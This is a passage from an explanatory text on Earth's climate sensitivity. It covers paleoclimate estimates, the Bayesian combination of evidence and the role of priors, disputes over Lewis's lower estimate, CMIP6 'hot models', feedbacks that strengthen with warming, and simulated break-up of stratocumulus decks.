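The early Eocene, between about 53 and 49 million years ago, was far hotter than the Pliocene and had no large ice sheets. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) reported that sea-temperature proxies, taken at face value, implied a global average of 33 to 34 °C. In 2020, Gordon Inglis and colleagues combined several methods and got about 27 °C (range 23 to 30 °C), still some 13 °C above the pre-industrial level. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a CO2 range of 1,150 to 2,500 ppm for the period.

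Dividing 13 °C by the number of CO2 doublings gives 4.1 to 6.4 °C per doubling. This is closer to Earth system sensitivity than to ECS, because part of the warming came from the absence of ice and from different vegetation and geography. After roughly adjusting for such differences, Inglis and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 3.1 °C (range 1.8 to 4.4 °C).

The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, resembles an experiment because a large release of carbon raised CO2 within several thousand years, when there was little ice to complicate the response. Tierney and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the planet warmed by 5.6 °C, from 28.5 to 34.1 °C, and derived a sensitivity of 6.5 °C, with a 95% range of 5.7 to 7.4 °C. That range is narrower than the evidence justifies, because the result depends on how far CO2 rose. An increase from about 1,100 to 2,000 ppm gives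 6.5 °C. With the increase from 900 to 2,400 ppm used by Sherwood and colleagues, the same warming gives 4.0 °C, and allowing for extra methane and nitrous oxide reduces this to about 2.8 °C.

Estimates over longer periods are consistently high. *Toward a Cenozoic history of atmospheric CO2* (Cenozoic CO2 Proxy Integration Project, 2023) re-examined the CO2 proxies for the past 66 million years and found clearer evidence of a high Earth system sensitivity, between 5 and 8 °C per doubling. Emily Judd and colleagues (2024) combined proxies and simulations to reconstruct the past 485 million years. Global temperature ranged from 11 to 36 °C and followed CO2 closely, with about 8 °C of warming per doubling. Both estimates are close to or somewhat above the 6 °C that Hansen and colleagues (2008) calculated for Earth system sensitivity. However, ice, continents, vegetation and other greenhouse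 gases changed along with CO2 over millions of years, so the slope of temperature against CO2 includes their effects. The oceans survived even the hottest of these climates, but the Sun was slightly fainter then, so this does not settle whether a runaway greenhouse is possible.

The hot periods are weaker evidence for today's ECS than the ice age or the Pliocene. Even if sensitivity was 6.5 °C in the thermal maximum, the planet was already about 14 °C warmer than pre-industrial when that event began, and feedbacks may have been stronger then than they are now. The hot periods do support a larger warming over thousands of years than ECS alone implies, and they give some reason to suspect that sensitivity increases as the planet warms.

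## Combining the evidence, and why high values are hard to exclude

According to *Climate sensitivity* (Gavin, 2006), Charney's panel reached its range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C by averaging the results of two climate models, 2 °C and 4 °C, and allowing another half a degree at each end. For almost 30 years, studies that used a single kind of evidence struggled to improve on this range, and many could not completely exclude values above 6 °C.

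Each kind of evidence, taken alone, gives an estimate of climate sensitivity with a long upper tail, but for largely unrelated reasons. Several separate errors would therefore have to occur at once for the true sensitivity to be 6 °C. Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how probable that is.

### Bayes's rule

Sherwood and colleagues used the rule in this form:

p(S | E) ∝ p(E | S) × p(S)

The prior, p(S), is the probability assigned to a sensitivity S before looking at the evidence E. The likelihood, p(E | S), is the probability of that evidence if S were the true value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior, p(S | E), the probability of S given the evidence.

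Likelihood and posterior are easy to confuse. Suppose a medical test is right 95% of the time, and 1% of the people who take it have the disease. Of 10,000 people, 95 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 16% chance of being ill (the posterior), even though someone who is ill has a 95% chance of testing positive (the likelihood).

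Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, argue that many estimates of sensitivity contain this confusion, because researchers treat a measurement and its error bar as a probability distribution for the true value. In their example, a man drops a stone from head height and a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds, with an error of 0.25 seconds. Treating that measurement as a distribution gives the man a 16% chance of being under 60 cm tall and the same chance of being over 3.5 m, when the timing should add almost nothing to what everyone already knows about men's heights. Annan and Hargreaves find that this shortcut often gives reasonable results, but it hides the assumption of a flat prior.

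When lines of evidence are independent, their likelihoods multiply. For two roughly normal estimates of λ, this means averaging them, weighting each by one over its variance. The process evidence gives −1.30 ± 0.44 W/m² per °C, and the warming record, after the pattern correction, gives about −1.07 ± 0.55. The weights are 5.2 and 3.3, so the combined estimate is −1.21 ± 0.34, which is less uncertain than either. In terms of S, the central value is about 3.3 °C and the 90% range is 2.2 to 6.9 °C.

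The full calculation does this numerically. It draws hundreds of millions of random combinations of feedbacks, forcings and corrections, works out the past temperature changes each would have caused, and gives more weight to combinations that come close to the observed changes. The prior is flat for each of six feedbacks, which makes it flat for λ too.

Estimates can differ and still be compatible. If one line of evidence showed that S was above 3 °C and another showed that it was between 0 and 4 °C, S would have to be between 3 and 4 °C.

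### The 2020 result

Sherwood and colleagues found a median S of 3.1 °C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range (5th to 95th percentile) of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The chance of a value above 4.5 °C was 7%, and the chance of one below 1.5 °C was negligible. They then repeated the calculation with parts of the evidence removed or assumptions changed.

| Calculation | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
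|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence, flat prior on λ | 2.3 °C | 3.1 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Without process evidence | 2.0 °C | 3.1 °C | 5.2 °C |
| Without the warming record | 2.0 °C | 2.9 °C | 4.6 °C |
| Without cold past climates | 2.3 °C | 3.2 °C | 5.1 °C |
| Without warm past climates | 2.2 °C | 3.1 °C | 5.1 °C |
| Without any past climates | 2.2 °C | 3.3 °C | 6.4 °C |
| All evidence, flat prior on S | 2.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 5.7 °C |
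| Flat prior on S, without process evidence | 2.3 °C | 3.7 °C | 6.9 °C |

The warming record is the strongest evidence against low values, but it does not help exclude high ones, since removing it slightly lowers the 95th percentile. Evidence from past climates, especially the ice age, matters most at the upper end. Removing only the cold or only the warm periods makes a modest difference, because each partly substitutes for the other, but removing both raises the upper limit by 1.7 °C.

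Sherwood and colleagues also asked what would have to be wrong for S to lie outside the traditional range. A value of 1.5 °C or less would require clouds to dampen warming, aerosols to have had almost no cooling effect (or the future pattern of ocean warming to be much more uneven than expected), and temperature changes in both the ice age and the Pliocene to have been smaller than the proxies indicate. A value above 4.5 °C would require three other things:

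- a total cloud feedback stronger than satellites and detailed simulations suggest. If the other feedbacks have their central values, it would have to be about 0.86 W/m² per °C, nearly twice the central estimate;
- aerosol cooling near the strong end of its range, or an unusually large pattern effect;
- a much weaker forcing from ice sheets and dust in the ice age than most studies find, or feedbacks that are much weaker in cold climates but hardly change in warm ones.

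None of these is absurd on its own. The cloud feedback, for example, would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above its central value. The probability is low because all three would have to occur together.

### Errors that the evidence might share

That reasoning fails if one mistake could distort several kinds of evidence in the same direction. Climate models are an obvious possible source of such a mistake, because researchers use them to interpret all three kinds of evidence. Modellers also know how much the planet has warmed, and may have discarded models that did not match. Sherwood and colleagues tried to guard against these problems by checking the main feedbacks against present-day observations, and by using estimates of aerosol forcing that do not depend on the temperature record.

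Some errors shared between lines of evidence would largely cancel. For example, if clouds respond less to the pattern of ocean warming than models suggest, the estimate from the warming record, once corrected for that pattern, is too high, but the estimate from past climates may be too low.

Sherwood and colleagues found one plausible error that would not cancel when the evidence is combined. If the faster warming of the western Pacific is a lasting response to CO2 that the models miss, both the process evidence and the warming record overstate sensitivity. To test the effect, they assumed that half the variance in the pattern correction was common to both. The 90% range from these two kinds of evidence widened only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because the shared error is small compared with the separate ones. But the test treated the error as equally likely to go either way, whereas correcting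 the suspected error would only lower the estimate. The test therefore shows that the size of the error is manageable, but it is little help in judging the upper tail.

Sherwood and colleagues also replaced many of the normal distributions with ones that make surprises more likely. This widened the 90% range only to 2.2–4.9 °C, because surprises in separate lines of evidence rarely coincide. Of the tests they considered plausible, the flat prior on S had the largest effect, raising the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C from 7% to 18%. They advise readers to trust the 66% range more than the 90% range, since the tails depend most on mathematical choices and on errors nobody has thought of.

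### Roe and Baker's argument

All of these ranges extend further above the median than below it, mainly because S is the forcing divided by the magnitude of λ. With a forcing of 4.0 and λ = −1.3 ± 0.4, the central estimate of S is 3.1 °C, and the ends of the λ range give 2.4 and 4.4 °C.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, made this the basis of a much stronger claim. They assumed that the feedback factor f has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that warming without feedbacks, ΔT₀, is 1.2 °C. Because ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f), the probability density of the warming is

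h(ΔT) = (1 / σ√(2π)) × (ΔT₀ / ΔT²) × exp[−½ ((1 − m − ΔT₀/ΔT) / σ)²]

The exponential is the bell curve for f, rewritten in terms of warming. The factor ΔT₀/ΔT² is needed because, at high sensitivities, a small interval of f covers a wide interval of ΔT. A small error in f is multiplied by roughly the square of the gain, so at a gain of 3 an error of 0.1 in f becomes an error of about 0.9 in the gain, or 1.1 °C. The resulting curve for ΔT fitted a wide range of published estimates well, although their methods had little in common.

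Roe and Baker concluded that the long tail is an inevitable result of strong positive feedbacks, and that better knowledge of clouds and other processes would do little to narrow the range. They expected the next IPCC report to give much the same range, and it did. The likely range was 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013.

The reasoning behind the forecast was weaker. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accept that feedbacks amplify errors but point out that Roe and Baker measured uncertainty in two ways, using the standard deviation for f and the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the IPCC range, for sensitivity. The next table gives this chance for a mean f of 0.65, leaving out the impossible cases where f is 1 or more.

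| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance above 8 °C | Total above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19% | 12% | 31% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |

The second column hardly changes between 0.20 and 0.10, which is the insensitivity that Roe and Baker noticed. This is because probability moves into the interval from above as fast as it leaves from below, as would happen with any distribution for an interval just above its centre. Meanwhile, the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 12% to 2%. Hannart and colleagues show that, by ordinary measures of spread, the uncertainty in sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f, and somewhat faster when the uncertainty is large.

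In the 2020 assessment, process evidence alone gives a standard deviation of 0.44 for λ and a 66% range for S that is 2.3 °C wide. Adding the other evidence narrows that range to 1.3 °C wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 for λ. The range and the standard deviation both shrink by a little over 40%.

Zaliapin and Ghil object that feedbacks need not stay constant as the planet warms, which matters more for the far tail. Roe and Baker had considered this and found that the known curvature in thermal emission and water vapour was equivalent to lowering the feedback factor f by only 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the skew completely would take changes about 25 times as large. The skew is therefore real, but researchers can still shorten the tail.

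### How much the prior matters

Roe and Baker's formula is mathematically the same as a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior on feedbacks. Many earlier studies used a flat prior on S instead, on the grounds that it expressed ignorance, but that choice gives much more weight to high sensitivities. With a forcing of 4.0, sensitivities from 2.5 to 5 °C span 0.8 in λ, and those from 10 to 20 °C span only 0.2. A flat prior on λ therefore gives the higher band a quarter of the weight of the lower one, while a flat prior on S gives it four times the weight. A flat prior on S from 0 to 20 °C implies a 78% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C before any evidence is considered.

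The choice of prior has a large effect when evidence is weak, as it is for the Pliocene. With a flat prior on S, the Pliocene evidence gave a 90% range of 1.9 to 12.9 °C. The same evidence implies a λ of about −1.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.46 after combining the errors in forcing, temperature and pattern. A flat prior on λ then gives a range of roughly 2 to 7 °C, so nearly half of the original upper limit came from the flat prior on S.

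Nicholas Lewis, who reanalysed the 2020 assessment, reports in *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* that the assessment's warming-record evidence, with a flat prior on S up to 20 °C, gives a median of 8.5 °C and a 95th percentile of 18.6 °C. The prior's own 95th percentile is 19 °C, so the evidence barely changes the top end. With a prior designed to have as little influence as possible, the median is 4.2 °C and the 95th percentile is 13.7 °C.

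Annan and Hargreaves, who were both on Sherwood's team, see no principled basis for the flat prior on S. No prior can represent ignorance, and a flat prior on λ would be no worse a representation of it than a flat prior on S. Both flat priors also need a cut-off, because evidence that cannot exclude the extremes would otherwise leave infinite probability there. The usual cut-off for S, 10 °C, is hard to justify. Annan and Hargreaves prefer to show results for several priors, including one (half of a Cauchy distribution) that gives a 50% chance of S above 5 °C and then declines slowly, so that it does not rule out high values in advance.

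*Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry, 2011) discusses an earlier paper in which Annan and Hargreaves found that results from a flat prior depend heavily on its cut-off. Using priors they considered reasonable, they put the chance of a sensitivity below 4.5 °C at about 95%. Curry objected that too little is known about sensitivity to justify precise probabilities, and suggested methods such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives lower and upper bounds on how far the evidence supports a claim.

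Later work partly supports this caution. The 2020 assessment used much more evidence and still found only an 82 to 93% chance that S is below 4.5 °C, depending on the prior. But reporting that range does much of what Curry asked for while keeping Bayes's rule.

Sherwood and colleagues preferred the flat prior on λ for physical reasons. To make S flat while keeping each feedback at a plausible size, they had to assume in advance that feedbacks offset one another, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one feedback and the sum of the rest. A discovery about Arctic ice would then change the estimate for tropical clouds, even without new evidence about clouds. That is a good reason to treat the flat prior on S as a stress test, but it is less clear that this prior should count equally as a description of what scientists believe.

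### The 2026 update

Cooper and colleagues put their corrections for the ice-age and Pliocene warming patterns into the same Bayesian calculation, along with newer, larger estimates of temperature change in both periods. They left the process evidence and the warming record as they were in 2020. The larger temperature changes alone would have raised the sensitivity estimate substantially, but the pattern corrections more than offset that increase.

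| | Median | 66% range | 90% range | Chance above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, flat prior on λ | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C | 7% |
| 2026, flat prior on λ | 2.8 °C | 2.4–3.4 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C | about 2% |
| 2020, flat prior on S | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C | 18% |
| 2026, flat prior on S | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.8 °C | 2.3–4.6 °C | about 6% |

The 2026 chances in the last column are estimates from the published percentiles, assuming that λ is roughly normal in the upper tail. The same method reproduces the published 7% for the first row. With either prior, the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C has fallen by about two thirds. The choice of prior also matters less, as expected with better evidence. It now changes the 95th percentile by 0.6 °C, compared with 1.0 °C in 2020.

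The 2% figure assumes that the calculation is set up correctly, and the main doubt is whether the pattern corrections are right. Suppose, for illustration, that the corrections have a one-in-four chance of being badly wrong, and that the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C would then be 15%. The overall chance is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 15%, or a little over 5%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the corrections are wrong. A fair reading of the 2026 result is that a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is clearly less likely than it seemed in 2020, with a probability nearer 5% than 2%.

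### Lewis's lower estimate

A 2022 reanalysis by Lewis kept the Bayesian framework of the 2020 assessment but changed parts of the method and many of the inputs. The median fell to 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. If these estimates are right, high values are much less likely than the 2020 assessment found.

Some of Lewis's changes correct the 2020 team's method. Lewis found that the team had calculated its likelihoods in an invalid way, which made high values look too unlikely on the warming-record evidence, but says the effect on the combined result was small. Correcting the error and using a different prior slightly raised the 2020 estimate, so these changes do not explain why Lewis's estimate is lower.

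The forcing matters much more. In most models the energy imbalance falls steeply in the first decade or so and more slowly afterwards, so the straight line fitted to 150 years of data to estimate S starts below the true forcing. Lewis argues that dividing by this line's slope requires using its starting point as the forcing, which is about 14% lower than the true value. Sherwood and colleagues used the true forcing, which Lewis says inflated their process and historical estimates by about 16%. With λ = −1.3, a forcing of 3.4 gives 2.6 °C, compared with 3.1 °C for the true forcing.

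This correction, a similar correction to the ratio between ECS and S, and updated IPCC values for some inputs account for 55% of the total reduction. The total is roughly 1 °C, so these changes alone would lower the median to about 2.6 °C. Most of the rest comes from new choices of values for ice-age cooling and forcing and for two Pliocene ratios. Changes to cloud feedback, aerosols and the pattern effect, which Lewis concedes are more uncertain, contribute less than a fifth.

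Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest criticised Lewis's reanalysis in a 2024 opinion piece, and Sherwood added to the criticism in 2025 when he reviewed Lewis's formal comment on that piece. By Lewis's account, they regarded most of the differences as matters of opinion about methods and priors. They also thought Lewis had made the aerosol cooling and the pattern effect too small and too certain, and so had wrongly used the warming record to rule out a high sensitivity. Sherwood objected that the lower forcing was inconsistent with the feedbacks and that Lewis's choice of prior had narrowed the range.

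Lewis has a good answer to some of this. On its own, the warming record in the reanalysis gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 7.6 °C, which rules out very little. Restoring the original aerosol estimates changes the final median by less than 0.05 °C, and Lewis gives the pattern effect the same uncertainty as in 2020. Lewis also says that the new prior slightly widened the 2020 range. It is a Jeffreys prior, calculated from how informative the data are at each possible value, and Lewis favours it because a 90% range based on it should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Annan and Hargreaves reject such priors for practical use because these priors give no probability to outcomes that the observations cannot detect. The dispute hardly matters here, since Lewis agrees that a flat prior on λ is close to the Jeffreys prior.

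The argument about forcing is harder to settle. Lewis's geometry is correct if λ is the slope of that 150-year line. But the feedback estimates come partly from satellites and fine-scale simulations, which do not measure that slope directly, so Sherwood's complaint about consistency has some merit.

As a separate check, the 2025 energy budget, with Lewis's lower forcing and a small pattern correction of 0.2, implies a λ of −1.25 and a sensitivity of 2.7 °C, at the top of Lewis's 66% range. Satellite trends also count against models with sensitivities well below 3 °C. But the corrected ice-age evidence now best fits a sensitivity near 2 °C, and the 2026 update has moved the overall median about a third of the way from 3.1 °C towards Lewis's figure. Lewis's central value is probably somewhat too low, but the two sides now differ less than they did in 2022.

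### How quickly the range could narrow

The estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed considerably between 2013 and 2026, mostly because researchers reinterpreted old evidence. Future warming will also help narrow it, because greenhouse gases will dominate the forcing more as aerosol pollution falls, and the warming will stand out more clearly from natural variability.

Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, estimated how much future observations could reveal about climate sensitivity. They chose a true sensitivity, used a simple climate model to generate artificial measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat under a middling emissions scenario, and then tried to recover the sensitivity from those measurements. They treated every model parameter as unknown. Earlier studies of this kind had assumed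 that the forcing from CO2 and the heat capacity of the deep ocean were known, which makes sensitivity look easier to learn than it is.

With a true ECS of 3 °C and a true TCR of 1.6 °C, measurements from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the 90% range of ECS by 42% and that of TCR by 65%. The range for temperature in 2100 shrank from 1.6 to 0.5 °C. A low sensitivity was also fairly easy to identify, with an estimate within 7% of the true value and a 90% range 1.2 °C wide by the end of the century.

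High values were much harder to estimate. When the true ECS was about 5 °C, the central estimate in 2100 was still 16% off and the 90% range was 2.9 °C wide. In some of the experiments, the range in 2050 was slightly wider than the starting range. Most of the warming this century comes from the upper ocean and the atmosphere, which respond within years, but a high sensitivity appears mainly in the warming of the deep ocean, which takes centuries. Measurements also cannot easily distinguish a strong forcing with strongly stabilising feedbacks from a weaker forcing with weaker ones, because both can produce the same warming for many decades.

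These results apply only to records of global temperature and ocean heat. Longer satellite records of clouds and better proxies from past climates could narrow the range faster, and the 2026 update shows how quickly a new analysis can change the upper limit. But if sensitivity is high, temperature measurements alone are unlikely to show it this century, although they will determine TCR much sooner.

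## Climate models and whether feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms

Estimates of climate sensitivity based on climate processes, the warming record and past climates must all be extrapolated to a planet several degrees warmer than today's. A global climate model can simulate that planet directly, and researchers can change CO2 alone and repeat the run. But models give different values for sensitivity, and the range widened in the latest completed generation.

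### Reading sensitivity from a model

Modellers estimate S by fitting a straight line to the imbalance N and the warming in the 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of CO2. The line's slope is the model's λ, and its value at zero warming is the model's forcing.

Suppose the line passes through 5.2 W/m² at 2 °C of warming and 1.4 W/m² at 5 °C. Its slope is −3.8/3, or −1.27 W/m² per °C. The forcing, which is the line's value at zero warming, is 7.7 W/m², and the line reaches zero at 6.1 °C. Half of that warming, about 3.1 °C, is the model's effective sensitivity S.

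Modellers quadruple CO2 because the larger signal is easier to distinguish from natural swings. Halving the result to estimate the warming from one doubling assumes that the second doubling warms the planet as much as the first. The choice of years also matters, because the slope of energy imbalance against warming usually flattens after the first decade or two. In *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence* (2021), Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues therefore estimated the forcing from the first ten years and the eventual warming from years 21 to 150.

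### The hot models

Modelling centres run the same experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied most of the simulations for the IPCC's 2021 assessment. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that sensitivities in 27 CMIP6 models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C and averaged 3.9 °C. In the previous phase, they ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C and averaged 3.3 °C. As more results came in, the number of CMIP6 models with sensitivities above 4.5 °C reached twenty.

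The main cause of the rise was a greater loss of low cloud over the mid-latitude oceans. Part of this loss came from a more realistic balance of ice and liquid in cold clouds, which was a reasonable argument for believing the hotter models. But Sherwood and colleagues estimated in their 2020 assessment that there was only a 7% chance that S exceeds 4.5 °C, and many of the hot models warmed faster over recent decades than the planet did.

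For its main projections of global temperature, the IPCC combined the simulations with observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity. Many researchers who study impacts such as drought or crop losses continued to average all the models, which overstated the warming. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in *Nature* in 2022 and argued against weighting all models equally. They suggested describing impacts at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reaches it. Where the date matters, researchers could use only models whose TCR lies in the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

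Excluding hot models is sensible for a central projection, but it is a poor way to study the upper tail because it removes the models that could show how extreme warming would happen. The cut-off is also less well supported than it was, since Gyuleva and colleagues now estimate a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, although the warming record alone still gives an estimate of about 1.8 °C. A model can be hot at quadrupled CO2 without being hot now. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues examined six models in which half the warming from quadrupled CO2 exceeded 4.5 °C, and four of them warmed by less than 4.5 °C when CO2 was doubled.

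The seventh phase, CMIP7, is under way, and more than 30 centres are likely to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. The first runs took place in the spring of 2026, and the initial results are due later in the year, according to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). CMIP6 is therefore still the generation whose spread researchers know well.

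Models with much finer grids provide another check because they simulate storms directly. In an abstract for the European Geosciences Union session *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026), Hauke Schmidt and colleagues describe running one such model, ICON, with present sea temperatures and with seas 4 °C warmer, at grid spacings of 20, 10 and 5 km. λ moved towards zero as the grid became finer, and the change between 20 and 5 km was about as large as the whole spread among CMIP6 models in the same experiment. At 5 km, λ was within the CMIP6 range and very close to that of another fine-grid model, but the two fine-grid models differed significantly in how the feedback was split between sunlight and heat. Over the oceans outside the tropics, ICON's feedback was clearly more stabilising than that of any CMIP6 model. This is some evidence against the hot models,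 which lose much of their cloud there, but a 5 km grid still cannot resolve the eddies that sustain low cloud.

### Why each doubling can warm more than the last

Bloch-Johnson and colleagues collected results from 14 models run at more than one raised level of CO2. Ten came from CMIP6 and five from an archive of runs at least 1,000 years long, with one model in both. In 13 of the 14, the eventual warming per doubling increased with CO2. On average, quadrupling CO2 caused at least 1 °C more warming than twice the warming from one doubling. Halving the warming from a quadrupling therefore overstates the warming from the first doubling by at least 0.5 °C on average.

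Sherwood and colleagues had argued that this error roughly cancels another, because a 150-year run misses some slow warming. The five long-run models give limited support to that argument. In one, the 150-year method understated the warming from a doubling of CO2 by 0.4 °C, and in another, a British model called FAMOUS, it overstated it by 1.8 °C. On average the method overstated the warming by 8%, but that figure depends heavily on FAMOUS.

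There are three possible reasons for the rise:

- the forcing from each doubling grows;
- λ moves towards zero because there is more CO2 in the air;
- λ moves towards zero because the planet is warmer.

The forcing decreased with CO2 in about as many models as it increased. Extra CO2 had a small direct effect on λ, about +0.026 W/m² per °C for each doubling, because it blocks some of the wavelengths through which a warmer surface would shed heat. Excluding FAMOUS, warming itself explained 69% of the average increase in sensitivity. On average, λ moved towards zero by 0.029 W/m² per °C for each degree of warming, and it did so in ten of the 14 models.

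Water vapour is the most consistent cause. Air is nearly transparent to heat at wavelengths of about 8 to 12 micrometres, and much of the extra heat that a warmer surface emits escapes through this window. Vapour absorbs weakly there, but its absorption grows roughly with the square of the amount of vapour. After 5 °C of warming, the air holds about 40% more vapour and absorption in the window has about doubled. As absorption increases, each further degree of warming increases the heat escaping to space by less.

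Studies disagree about how fast this happens. In some single-column models, which calculate temperature and radiation at one place, cloud-free sensitivity peaks sharply at a surface temperature near 37 °C. *Temperature-dependence of the clear-sky feedback in radiative-convective equilibrium* traces at least part of such a peak to a widely used radiation code operating outside its valid range. More exact calculations gave an almost constant feedback above 27 °C, a temperature typical of tropical seas today. Other work has also found a constant cloud-free feedback. In any case, the effect is modest. On its own, the average change in cloud-free heat loss would make half the warming from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide 0.17 °C larger than the warming from a doubling. Including the sunlight absorbed by water vapour and darker ground raises this to 0.33 °C.

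The snow and ice feedback, by contrast, weakens as the planet warms. In these models, increasing absorption of sunlight by water vapour roughly offsets this, so the total sunlight feedback excluding clouds hardly changes with temperature.

Clouds account for the large differences between models. Their average contribution to the change in λ is close to zero, but they produce the largest increases and the only decrease. In CESM2, an American model with one of the largest increases, the cooling effect of cloud ice turning to droplets stops once little ice is left, and sensitivity rises sharply. The preprint *State dependence of cloud feedback and its implications for climate sensitivity* gives clouds a larger role, reporting that sensitivity rises steadily with the starting temperature because cloud feedback strengthens over the middle and high latitudes. It finds this both in CMIP6 models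 and in a wider range of runs by a US government laboratory.

The evidence is mixed. In another abstract from the EGU session, Anna Zehrung and colleagues fitted a simple model with two ocean layers to the temperatures simulated by 12 CMIP6 models at different CO2 levels. A constant λ was good enough for most of the 12, and a forcing that varied with the state of the climate worked best for the rest. These results are preliminary and do not clearly contradict the others, because most CMIP6 runs last only 150 years and end before the model reaches its eventual temperature, when any nonlinearity in the response is largest. But the results are a reason to expect state dependence to have little effect on warming this century.

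### A small curve and a long tail

Let λ₀ be the feedback parameter at the pre-industrial temperature and γ the amount by which λ rises per degree of warming. The energy balance becomes

N = F + λ₀ΔT + ½γ(ΔT)²

and at equilibrium

ΔT = [−λ₀ − √(λ₀² − 2γF)] / γ

The coefficient a in the earlier version of this equation equals −½γ, so a is about −0.015 for the average model. The next table uses γ = 0.03, close to the model average, and a forcing of 4.0 W/m² per doubling. Each cell gives the warming first with a constant λ, then with the γ term included.

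| λ₀ (W/m² per °C) | Doubled CO2 | Quadrupled CO2 | Eight times CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 2.2 → 2.3 °C | 4.4 → 4.6 °C | 6.7 → 7.1 °C |
| −1.3 | 3.1 → 3.2 °C | 6.2 → 6.7 °C | 9.2 → 10.5 °C |
| −1.0 | 4.0 → 4.3 °C | 8.0 → 9.3 °C | 12.0 → 15.7 °C |
| −0.8 | 5.0 → 5.6 °C | 10.0 → 13.3 °C | 15.0 °C → no solution |

Although the curvature is the same in every row, it adds 4% to the warming from quadrupled CO2 in the first row and 33% in the last. For a given forcing, the extra warming is roughly γ(ΔT)³/2F, so a planet that is twice as sensitive has about eight times as much extra warming. This is because a more sensitive planet warms further along the curve and starts with a weaker restoring force.

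The equation has no solution once 2γF exceeds λ₀², and other changes in the feedbacks then determine the temperature at which the planet settles. In an earlier paper, *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming* (2015), Bloch-Johnson and two colleagues found that, for values of λ₀ and γ they considered reasonable, the Earth could jump to a warmer state after only one or two doublings of CO₂.

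Among the 14 models, only FAMOUS seems to lose its restoring force at quadrupled CO2. Extrapolating from a 1,000-year run gives about 15 °C of eventual warming. At eight times CO2, the fitted equation has no solution for four models, and for six it gives at least 3 °C more warming than a constant λ would. Most of these results are extrapolations, since few of the models have been run at that level. Recent, narrower estimates of S make the case in the last row of the table less likely, which reduces the danger from curvature more than it reduces central projections.

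### The break-up of stratocumulus decks

Low cloud may change suddenly, which a smooth curve would not capture. In 2019 Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel used a large-eddy simulation to study the stratocumulus decks of the subtropical oceans. According to CliMA, Schneider's climate-modelling project, an earlier study by Zhihong Tan, a graduate student in the group, had shown these clouds dissipating at high greenhouse gas levels.

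The simulation covered a patch of sea 4.8 km square and the 2.25 km of air above it, with grid cells 50 m wide and 10 m high. Earlier studies had mostly set the sea temperature in advance, but here it responded to the clouds, so thinner cloud let in more sunlight and warmed the water. A single column of tropical air represented the rest of the world. When the patch absorbed more energy, the model spread the surplus evenly over the globe. This warmed the tropical column, which set the temperature of the air above the patch. Each run continued until the clouds and the sea were steady.

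Between 400 and 1,200 ppm of CO2, the cloud deck thinned slightly but stayed intact. At 1,300 ppm it broke up into scattered cumulus. The subtropical sea warmed by about 10 °C and the tropics by about 8 °C, in addition to the ordinary warming from CO2.

A rough index of the deck's stability explains why:

(heat lost from the sea by evaporation ÷ cooling of the cloud tops) × (thickness of the cloud ÷ height of its top)

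Theory suggests that a deck breaks up when this index exceeds about 0.6. More CO2 and water vapour overhead weaken the cooling, while a warmer sea evaporates more and strengthens the mixing that draws in dry air. The index rose from 0.42 (107/74 × 370/1,270) at 400 ppm to 0.70 (121/62 × 350/970) at 1,200 ppm. After the break-up, evaporation rose to 209 W/m² and the cooling fell to 5 W/m². Lowering CO2 to 1,200 ppm did not restore the deck, because the sea was now hot and the air above it moist. The deck formed again only below 300 ppm.

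The thresholds depend strongly on how much the sinking of air over the subtropics weakens with warming, since weaker sinking favours cloud.

| Weakening of the sinking air per °C of tropical warming | Deck breaks up at about | Deck re-forms below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 ppm | 300 ppm |
| 1% | 1,400 ppm | 500 ppm |
| 3% | 2,200 ppm | 1,900 ppm |

These figures are for CO2-equivalent, which includes the effect of other long-lived greenhouse gases. In some other set-ups, the clouds broke up at as little as 800 ppm, but those set-ups implied unrealistic energy flows between the tropics and subtropics.

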